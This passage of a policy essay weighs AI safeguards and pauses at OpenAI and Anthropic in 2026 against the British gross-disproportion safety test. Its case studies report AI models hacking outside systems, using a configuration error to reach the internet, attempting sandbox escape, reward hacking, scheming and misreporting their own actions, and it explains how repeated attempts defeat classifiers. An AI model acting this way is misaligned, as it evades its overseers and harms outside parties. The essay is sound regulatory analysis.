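Broader classifiers also block much more. Fable 5's safeguards cover more topics than the weapons classifier, and they pass blocked requests to a less capable model instead of refusing them. When Fable 5 launched in June 2026, Anthropic said the safeguards triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions on average. A session can contain many queries, so that figure is not directly comparable with 0.05%.

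The average also doesn't show who was affected. Anthropic had deliberately blocked almost all biology queries. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article on independent tests of Fable 5, reports that safeguards reduced the model's accuracy on a set of graduate-level science questions from 93.18% to 55.56%. The safeguards could make the model nearly useless to a biologist, while someone writing advertisements might never notice them.

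Anthropic has since narrowed its classifiers. In August it changed Fable 5's safeguards so that the model passed about 85% fewer biology requests to a weaker model. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) reported in September that some users of the next version, Fable 5.1, could also see roughly 60% fewer cybersecurity interventions per session. Anthropic says Fable 5.1's safeguards still trigger more often than those of its Opus 5 model.

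HSE's method would count the business Anthropic lost through these interventions but not the inconvenience to its users. Some business was clearly at risk. Joseph Perla, founder of a company that directs customers' requests to different AI models, told Axios that his users wanted to rely less on Claude, partly because of the interventions. The lost sales may well exceed the cost of the computing, but Anthropic has not published a figure for them.

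Choosing how wide to make a classifier is therefore itself a decision about reasonable practicability. Anthropic sets its classifiers to catch some requests it knows are probably harmless, and it made this safety margin much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier launch. Suppose that widening the margin in the invented case would lose the developer £4 million of business and avert only £200,000 more fraud. With a disproportion factor of 10, the wider margin passes the test if it cuts the chance of the attack by a further 1 in 10,000. A developer could repeat this calculation each time it considers moving the boundary.

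OpenAI's overhead of about 20% comes from monitoring its own models during training and testing. OpenAI says in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that the figure is a share of the computing it monitors and varies a great deal between tasks. The Next Web reports in *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* that OpenAI will not bill customers for it, so the whole overhead would count as the developer's own cost under HSE's rules.

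### What developers gave up in 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI's AI agents hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI then paused some kinds of work on its most advanced models, including research runs that could execute code or use tools with internet access. For two weeks, it also stopped reinforcement learning on the latest models it meant to release. In this form of training, a model earns rewards for completing tasks. OpenAI's largest planned training run was still on hold on 18 August.

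OpenAI said that its new security standards had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research", but gave no figure. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports outside experts' estimate that OpenAI spent between $4 million and $15 million on computing to investigate the hack. That estimate excludes the cost of the pause, during which other research and work on customer products continued.

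In September, OpenAI stopped training its most capable models for the second time, after a research model used a configuration error to gain limited internet access. The pause lasted 11 days, according to Radar Digital's *OpenAI resumes AI training with internet blocked* (2026). The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that the company used the time to have teams of AI agents try to break out of their restricted environments. The agents found previously unknown flaws, which OpenAI fixed before training resumed on 1 October.

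One flaw was in Brotli, a data compression tool that many other organisations use, and its developers have since released corrected versions. Under HSE's rules, the benefits of the pause would include the protection of everyone who uses Brotli. OpenAI could hardly have predicted that benefit when it stopped training.

Later in September, OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra's expected October release. NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Cancels GPT-6.1 Astra Debut After Tests Flag Safety Concerns* reports that the model was less likely than its predecessor to give up on difficult tasks. But Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it did not meet the company's standard for staying within its authorised task or for telling users clearly what it had done. *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior* (Moon, 2026) also attributes the decision to safety standards.

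This was the most direct sacrifice of the three because OpenAI gave up a product it could have sold. But its customers could keep using earlier models, and some will presumably pay for a later one. OpenAI's loss is therefore smaller than the revenue GPT-6.1 Astra would have earned, though an outsider cannot tell by how much.

Anthropic's sacrifices were more spread out. In February it discarded three days of training on Mythos Preview, an earlier version of Mythos, because the model had begun earning rewards without doing its tasks properly. In April the company said it would not release Mythos to the public because of cyber security concerns, according to Gizmodo's *Anthropic says it hit the brakes on AI testing following autonomous hacks*.

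That month Anthropic also froze all changes to the reinforcement learning environments in which it trains its models. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) says the freeze lasted about a month, during which the company found problems in more than 10% of the environments it was using. The company moved roughly 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, and paused work on most new features. After disclosing in July that its models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems, it paused some cyber security tests and stopped using its higher-risk training environments for several weeks.

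Part of this would be easy to price. If each engineer costs £400,000 a year, moving 150 of them for three months costs £15 million. Anthropic would find it harder to estimate what the postponed features would have earned.

On 12 June 2026, Anthropic had to suspend Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for all users because US export controls required it to keep foreign nationals from using them, and it could not check nationalities quickly enough. Some US organisations regained access to Mythos 5 later that month, and Fable 5 returned on 1 July.

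### Did either company weigh cost against risk?

Neither company appears to have published a comparison of what its pauses or withheld models cost with the risk they averted. OpenAI's August announcement describes the danger and the new safeguards but doesn't estimate how much the two-week pause in training reduced the risk. OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra because the model fell short of a standard. That standard resembles the upper limit in HSE's tolerability framework, above which risk must be reduced whatever the cost, except that OpenAI set it itself and did not express it as a level of risk.

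Anthropic has published some evidence about the benefits. It deliberately trained a model on 80 environments in which models could cheat, then tested it in simulations based partly on the summer's incidents. The model tried to break out of its simulated environment and attack simulated outside systems. Anthropic's public models did not misbehave to the same degree. These results are a good reason to think that finding and fixing such environments prevents harm, but they don't show how likely a badly trained model would be to escape in reality, or what it would do if it escaped.

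The closest thing to a published weighing of this kind is Anthropic's explanation of its biology safeguards. Anthropic says that to avoid releasing Fable 5 with its biological capabilities exposed, it could either block almost every biology query or delay the model until it had a more precise classifier. It blocked the queries, although it knew this would frustrate legitimate users, because misuse "could potentially be catastrophic". It rejected the delay because that would have kept the model and its benefits from everyone for "weeks or months".

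An HSE inspector would recognise the comparison of options, but would want to know more about the one Anthropic rejected, which was to hold the model back. Holding it back would have left less risk for those weeks than releasing it with a classifier that somebody might defeat. Under the gross-disproportion test, Anthropic would have had to show that the cost of delay was grossly disproportionate to the risk it would have avoided. It would have needed an estimate of the sales it would permanently lose, and at least a rough upper limit on the chance that an attacker would get past the classifier before the better one was ready.

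## Where does the test fail for AI, and can it be repaired?

British safety law assumes that somebody can estimate the risk and that somebody else has the authority to check the estimate. It also relies on established good practice, losses of a manageable size and a duty-holder who controls the danger. AI strains all of these assumptions, some much more than others. For example, even if Anthropic estimated how likely an attacker was to get past its classifier, no inspector would have the job of checking the figure.

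### Good practice that is only months old

HSE settles most ALARP questions by comparing what a duty-holder does with relevant good practice, but there is little established practice to compare AI developers with. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* points out that engineers in other fields derive their safety requirements from established regulations and industry standards, which don't yet exist for the most capable AI models. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* says that established risk-management methods have seen comparatively limited use in frontier AI.

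The little practice that exists quickly becomes outdated. Anthropic's first weapons classifiers needed far more computing than the version the company described a year later, so a standard written around them would have been expensive to follow and soon obsolete.

HSE partly addresses this by revising good practice as technology improves. Where no good practice exists, the duty-holder has to evaluate the risk explicitly, so a young industry is still bound by the duty even though it has less established practice to rely on.

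A regulator could also specify a result and leave the method open. Engineers do this with safety integrity levels. They assess a hazard, work out how much a protective system must reduce the risk, and use that to set how reliable the system must be. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* suggests that equivalent standards could help with AI, while noting long-standing reservations about them. For a classifier, the standard might limit the share of dangerous requests it misses in an agreed set of tests. A developer could then use whichever technique was cheapest at the time.

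Frequent revision can also cause problems. The Nuclear Regulatory Taskforce found that good practice in the nuclear industry can follow the latest plant design, so demands rise without a clear link to increased risk. Careless AI developers could lower the standard if a regulator accepted whatever most developers did. Fraser and Bello y Villarino objected to the EU's draft AI Act partly because a "vaguely defined 'state of the art'" would decide how much risk society had to bear.

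The lack of settled good practice in AI doesn't rule out the test, because good practice is only a starting point. *Government ‘slow walking’ on delivering nuclear regulatory overhaul* (Wangmo, 2026) describes a new ONR policy, which emphasises that good practice is a regulatory concept and isn't prescribed by law. An AI regulator could likewise recognise a practice provisionally and let a developer argue for something better. But AI developers would have to estimate risks explicitly far more often than a warehouse firm does.

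### Estimates that differ by orders of magnitude

Unlike a petrol shut-off valve, an AI safeguard has to work against people who look for ways round it, so its test results may be a poor guide to how much harm it prevents. Suppose a classifier blocks 99% of dangerous requests and each attempt is independent. An attacker who tries 100 times still has a 63% chance of getting at least one request through, so the classifier reduces this attacker's chance of any success by only 37%.

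Measurements of a model's behaviour have a similar limitation. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* cites work by OpenAI and Apollo Research on reducing scheming, in which a model secretly pursues aims its developer did not intend. They cut the rate of scheming from over 10% to under 1%. An ALARP calculation would also need estimates of how often scheming leads to harm in real use and how much harm results.

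*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) observes that when developers rely on capability thresholds, nobody measures the risk itself, so nobody knows how far the safeguards reduce it. The paper tries to fill this gap for cyber attacks by estimating the number of attackers, how often each one attacks, the chance of success and the damage done, then multiplying these to get the expected harm.

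Nine cyber security experts estimated how AI would change each of the four factors in one scenario. They disagreed much more about quantities, such as the number of attackers, than about probabilities, which cannot exceed 1. They also disagreed more when they considered more capable AI. Because the factors are multiplied together, if each estimate is three times too high, the expected harm is 81 times too high. Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact numbers to make decisions.

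Experts sometimes disagree because they are answering different questions. In *AI Persuasion as a Threat to Human Control* (2026), one participant thought persuasion by an AI system would raise the chance of a harmful decision by less than 5%, because other AI systems would detect the problem. Several put the increase above 30%. Participants who gave low estimates tended to allow for obstacles to the attack, while those who gave high ones seemed to assume the attack had already overcome them. A clearer questionnaire might bring the estimates closer together.

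It would do less for estimates of the worst outcomes. The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy puts the chance of an existential catastrophe caused by AI at 99%, according to *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025). *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) gives a figure below 0.01% for Yann LeCun, another prominent AI researcher. These estimates differ by a factor of about 10,000.

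Surveys show the same problem less dramatically. In a 2023 survey, 1,321 AI researchers estimated the chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of human power. Their median answer was 5% and their mean was 16.2%. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that the median answer from an audience at Harvard was between 40% and 60%. That audience was hardly typical, and the question was worded slightly differently.

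*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* found that the experts least familiar with AI safety were also the least concerned about catastrophe. *The Economics of p(doom)* describes two camps, one that sees AI as a controllable tool and one that sees it as an uncontrollable agent. Averaging the two camps' estimates would produce a number that neither had reason to believe.

Experts do better with narrower questions. In *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 general forecasters estimated the yearly risk of a human-caused epidemic that kills 100,000 people. The median expert put the risk at 0.3%, and at 1.5% if large language models reached certain capabilities, such as matching a top team of virologists at solving laboratory problems.

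At £2 million a death, that increase amounts to an expected loss of £2.4 billion a year. A safeguard that removed a tenth of that loss would be worth £240 million, and a disproportion factor of 10 would raise the spending ceiling to £2.4 billion. If the increase were a hundred times smaller, the ceiling would still be £24 million, enough for the £20 million verified-access scheme in the earlier example. But the estimate covers every model with these capabilities, so one developer's safeguard might remove much less than a tenth.

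There are also ways to reduce disagreement. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) sets out a procedure in which experts make estimates alone, explain them in writing, discuss the points on which they differ most, and then estimate again. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* describes a similar process working in practice. After respondents saw one another's forecasts and the results of a randomised trial of whether AI improved people's laboratory skills, their estimates of biological risk converged to a notably narrower range.

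Agreement doesn't guarantee accuracy, and choosing whom to ask is difficult. In that study, forecasters with strong track records predicted the trial's results better than biosecurity and virology experts did. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) reports a shortage of people who understand both AI development and the fields where AI might cause harm.

A developer may therefore be able to say whether a safeguard clears its break-even probability for a well-defined kind of misuse, even without a precise estimate. For human extinction, the result would depend almost entirely on which expert the developer asked.

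### A one-in-a-billion chance of eight billion deaths

At £2 million a death, the deaths of all eight billion people would be valued at £16 quadrillion, well over a hundred times the world's yearly economic output. Reducing the chance of that by one in a billion is worth £16 million. With a disproportion factor of 10, a developer would have to spend up to £160 million to achieve it. The three-month delay in the earlier example would cost less than that, £150 million, even if the developer never recovered the revenue. A developer could refuse almost no precaution, because it could rarely prove that the precaution did not reduce the chance of extinction by one in a billion.

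The £16 million might be a reasonable price if the reduction in risk were real. At the British value of safety, a person would pay a fifth of a penny to reduce their own risk of death by one in a billion, and eight billion people paying that much would raise £16 million. This probably overstates what the world would pay, because most people are poorer than the British, but it also leaves out future generations.

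Nobody can tell a one-in-a-billion reduction in the chance of extinction from no reduction at all, or from an increase. A delay might let a careless rival take the lead. If that raised the chance by two in a billion, the calculation that had required the delay would count heavily against it.

An upper limit on tolerable risk would deal with part of this problem. If AI had a 1 in 10,000 yearly chance of killing everyone, each person's risk would be exactly at HSE's limit for the public, but the average toll would be 800,000 deaths a year. HSE's criterion for an accident that kills 50 people is 1 in 5,000 a year, which allows an average of only one death a century. Applying that average to an accident that kills eight billion people would require a limit of 1 in 800 billion a year, which no developer could show it had met.

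A government would have to choose a figure somewhere in that enormous range. *The Economics of p(doom)* frames the choice as the highest probability of catastrophe that a benevolent planner would accept in return for faster economic growth. Whatever the figure, a limit could have a large effect. The AI researchers' median estimate of 5%, spread evenly over a century, is about 1 in 2,000 a year, five times HSE's limit for the public. A regulator that believed the estimate would demand a lower risk regardless of the cost. But the limit would not correct the calculation, which goes wrong for tiny reductions in risks that are already below the limit.

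HSE expects duty-holders to consider only hazards that are "a reasonably foreseeable cause of harm", so a developer might argue that human extinction is too speculative to count. However, HSE also says that whether to consider a foreseeable but unlikely event, such as an earthquake, depends on its consequences. The heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI would also struggle to call an AI catastrophe unforeseeable, since *The Economics of p(doom)* reports that they have mentioned probabilities of about 10% to 25%.

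The UK government describes the case law as covering risks that are "both foreseeable and not insignificant". The second condition might exclude a one-in-a-billion chance, but might not exclude one that amounts to eight deaths on average.

Foreseeability is more useful for judging individual safeguards. A developer could count a reduction in extinction risk only if somebody could describe a credible way the safeguard would prevent the catastrophe. Cutting off a model's internet access during training would qualify, but a warning on the company's website would not. This requirement would exclude frivolous claims, but the serious ones would still lack a number.

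Capping the disproportion factor helps least. At a factor of 1, the three-month delay would pass if it reduced the chance of extinction by about nine in a billion, compared with slightly under one in a billion at a factor of 10. When estimates differ ten-thousandfold, this roughly tenfold change rarely matters. Capping the loss would have more effect, but with a cap of a million deaths, the test would treat killing a million people as just as bad as killing everyone.

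The best repair combines a limit set by a public authority with a duty to adopt any safeguard that has a credible effect and is reasonable on its face. This resembles HSE's old precautionary rule for major-hazard sites. The combined rule would probably require developers to restrict internet access during training. It would not settle whether a developer had to accept a delay costing £150 million, because people who disagree about the danger will also disagree about whether the delay is reasonable.

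### Costs that fall on users and the public

HSE counts only the duty-holder's own costs, so its calculation would leave out most of what biologists lost when Anthropic blocked their queries to Fable 5. Including users' losses can change the result. Suppose the three-month delay also deprived users of benefits worth £300 million more than they would have paid for the model. With a disproportion factor of 10 and the developer's revenue permanently lost, the delay would have to reduce the yearly chance of an attack by about 1 in 47 to pass the test, instead of 1 in 150.

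The Nuclear Regulatory Taskforce makes the same complaint about nuclear power. It says ALARP does not explicitly include wider benefits to society, although regulators have sometimes used the word "trouble" to consider whether a plant should continue operating. The UK government has promised legislation to let ONR take account of national security, climate and economic growth.

That change may take a while. According to World Nuclear News' *UK nuclear regulators set out plans to implement reforms* (2026), the government expects to complete its nuclear reforms by the end of 2027, if Parliament's timetable allows. Wangmo reports that the Centre for British Progress found significant progress on only 10 of the Taskforce's 47 recommendations.

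HSE has a good reason for its narrow rule. A developer that believes its model will help cure cancer could otherwise use that hope to reject almost any safeguard, and nobody could check the claim. The government's nuclear plan reduces this danger by having the regulator, not the operator, consider wider benefits.

Radiation law separates the two questions more clearly. In a process called regulatory justification, officials decide whether the benefits of a use of radiation outweigh the harm to health. Keeping doses low is a separate duty. A government could similarly decide whether a class of AI models was worth having, and a developer could not then cite the cure for cancer again when arguing about a classifier. The Nuclear Regulatory Taskforce wants to abolish this process for new light-water reactors because other stages already consider the same issues, so an AI version would need to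 avoid such duplication.

HSE makes one allowance for a business's purpose. If the business's "very essence or ethos" depends on a particular design, HSE could not reject the design in a way that stopped the business, and would ask how to make the design as safe as reasonably practicable. HSE expects such cases to be rare. Anthropic launched Fable 5 with nearly all biology questions blocked, which is evidence against any developer's claim that a general-purpose model has to answer them.

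The test would work better for AI if it included users' losses and someone other than the developer checked the estimate of those losses. The broader case for having the model at all should not affect decisions about individual safeguards.

### Rivals with the same capability

HSE expects duty-holders to assess only risks that they can control or whose consequences they can mitigate. An AI developer controls its own model, but an attacker may be able to get the same help elsewhere. Suppose verified access would reduce the yearly chance of an attack by 1 in 1,000 if no other company offered a similar model. With a disproportion factor of 10, verified access passes the test if it reduces that chance by at least 1 in 2,000. It therefore fails if more than half of the attackers it turns away would succeed with a rival's model instead.

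When a rival is careless, some clauses let OpenAI adjust its safeguards and free Anthropic from its promise to delay. Both companies can partly defend these clauses by arguing that a safeguard achieves less when others don't use it. The gross-disproportion test allows that argument because it concerns the safeguard's benefit.

A developer might also say that it cannot afford to fall behind. HSE would reject this because it does not accept inability to pay as an excuse. Anthropic's argument that the least careful developers would set the pace if careful ones paused is harder to classify. It is partly about how little a pause would achieve and partly about the value of keeping a careful company at the front. An inspector would accept the first part if there were evidence for it, but the second part counts the company's commercial success as a safety benefit.

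HSE can disregard a company's competitive position because it also regulates the company's competitors. A chemical company that loses business to a careless rival can ask HSE to inspect the rival. An AI developer has no such remedy against a rival in another country, so disregarding competitive position is harder on the developer and may do less for the public.

Even so, a rival's release would not automatically justify removing a safeguard. HSE lets duty-holders relax controls when circumstances change, but only if the risk remains ALARP. Suppose the developer has already spent £15 million of the £20 million on setting up verified access, and keeping it would cost the remaining £5 million. At a factor of 10, the developer must keep it if it still prevents £500,000 of fraud, even if it no longer prevents any attacks. Under its condition that overall risk should not rise meaningfully, OpenAI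 could drop a safeguard that the gross-disproportion test would require it to keep.

Judging each developer separately can also produce a bad result for everyone. If two companies offer the same dangerous capability and attackers need only one, neither company can reduce the risk alone. Each could show that its own safeguard achieves nothing, although the two safeguards together would stop the attack.

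The Nuclear Regulatory Taskforce found a milder version of this problem in the nuclear sector. Duty-holders have to reduce only the risks they control, so a late safety improvement at a dockyard can affect safety at sea, and no one is responsible for the total risk. The Taskforce wants a "controlling mind", such as the Ministry of Defence for nuclear submarines, to oversee all the risks together.

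For AI, a regulator could achieve much the same by requiring both companies to adopt the safeguard and assessing its benefit on the assumption that both would comply. This fits the principle that those who create risks are responsible for managing them, which appears in the UK government's guide for the nuclear industry, *Ways of working principles to guide the application of ALARP and BAT*. The repair would work only among companies within the regulator's jurisdiction. A developer outside it could still legitimately argue that its safeguard achieved less.

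### A developer that checks its own figures

In British law, the duty-holder makes the first assessment, but an inspector may challenge it and a court can overrule it. The duty-holder also has to prove its case. A developer that applied the test voluntarily would choose its own disproportion factor, cost estimate and probability, and nobody could rule against it when the evidence was missing.

The choice of factor alone can change the decision. If verified access reduces the chance of an attack by 1 in 1,000, it passes at a factor of 10 but fails at a factor of 3, which requires a reduction of 1 in 350. HSE has used both factors, so the developer could find a precedent for either. Small choices also compound. Suppose a developer uses a factor of 3 where an inspector would use 10, and estimates the benefit at a third of the inspector's figure and the cost at 50% more. Together, these make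 the safeguard 15 times harder to justify.

*Clear, Compelling Arguments* warns of "paper safety", in which a safety case merely confirms a decision somebody has already made. The paper also says that the risk owner, or duty-holder, decides whether to accept the remaining risk or spend more on reducing it. Other industries normally work this way too, but there a regulator can usually disagree.

A regulator doesn't guarantee a sensible result either. The Nuclear Regulatory Taskforce found that nuclear companies often adopt expensive measures because complying is easier than arguing. It wants more tension between companies and regulators, with companies willing to defend a reasonable position and regulators willing to say what is good enough. Making the test voluntary removes the pressure to overspend, but it also removes the pressure to spend enough.

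A developer could still make voluntary assessment worthwhile by publishing its figures before it decides. Murray and colleagues hope that publishing specific estimates will help experts identify where they disagree. Critics could then recalculate the result with a different factor or probability and see which assumption the developer had relied on to reject a safeguard. At present they mostly have to argue about words such as "sufficient" and "acceptable".

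But publication would not give the critics power to enforce their answer. For the test to work as it does in British law, an outside body would have to set the factor, see the evidence behind the estimates and be able to require a safeguard when the developer failed to justify leaving it out. Without such a body, the test would still help the developer explain its decisions, but the developer would decide for itself whether they were justified.

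### Harms that should not be for sale

Some harms seem wrong to weigh against cost at all. Suppose an AI image generator can make sexual pictures of real people without their consent. A developer might value the victims' distress at £1 million, find that preventing it would cost £11 million, and refuse because the cost is more than 10 times the harm. Many people would say that the victims had a right not to be treated this way, and that the developer should not have done the calculation.

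British safety regulation already limits such trade-offs through absolute duties and an upper limit on risk. The EU's AI Act similarly bans some uses of AI, including certain kinds of social scoring. Legislators could therefore ban some uses of AI and apply the gross-disproportion test to the remaining risks.

The developer would still need a way to decide how much to spend on enforcing the prohibition. If the law banned the image generator from making these pictures, the developer might install a filter that missed one request in 10,000. A second filter might reduce that to one in 20,000, and a third to one in 21,000. Unless the law required perfection, somebody would have to decide when another filter was no longer worth adding. The gross-disproportion test could help with that decision, as long as the developer could not use it to justify offering the pictures as a feature.

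If no filter works well enough, the prohibition might require the developer to withdraw the image generator. That may be right for a serious violation, but applying the same rule to every small chance of harm would block almost every release.

Britain's habitats rules show how hard it is to limit a strict prohibition. The courts have interpreted the rules very strictly, and the UK government plans to issue guidance that regulators should exclude speculative risks and that negligible effects do not break the rules. Officials will then have to decide which risks are speculative and which effects are negligible, but they still cannot excuse a significant harm just because preventing it would be expensive.
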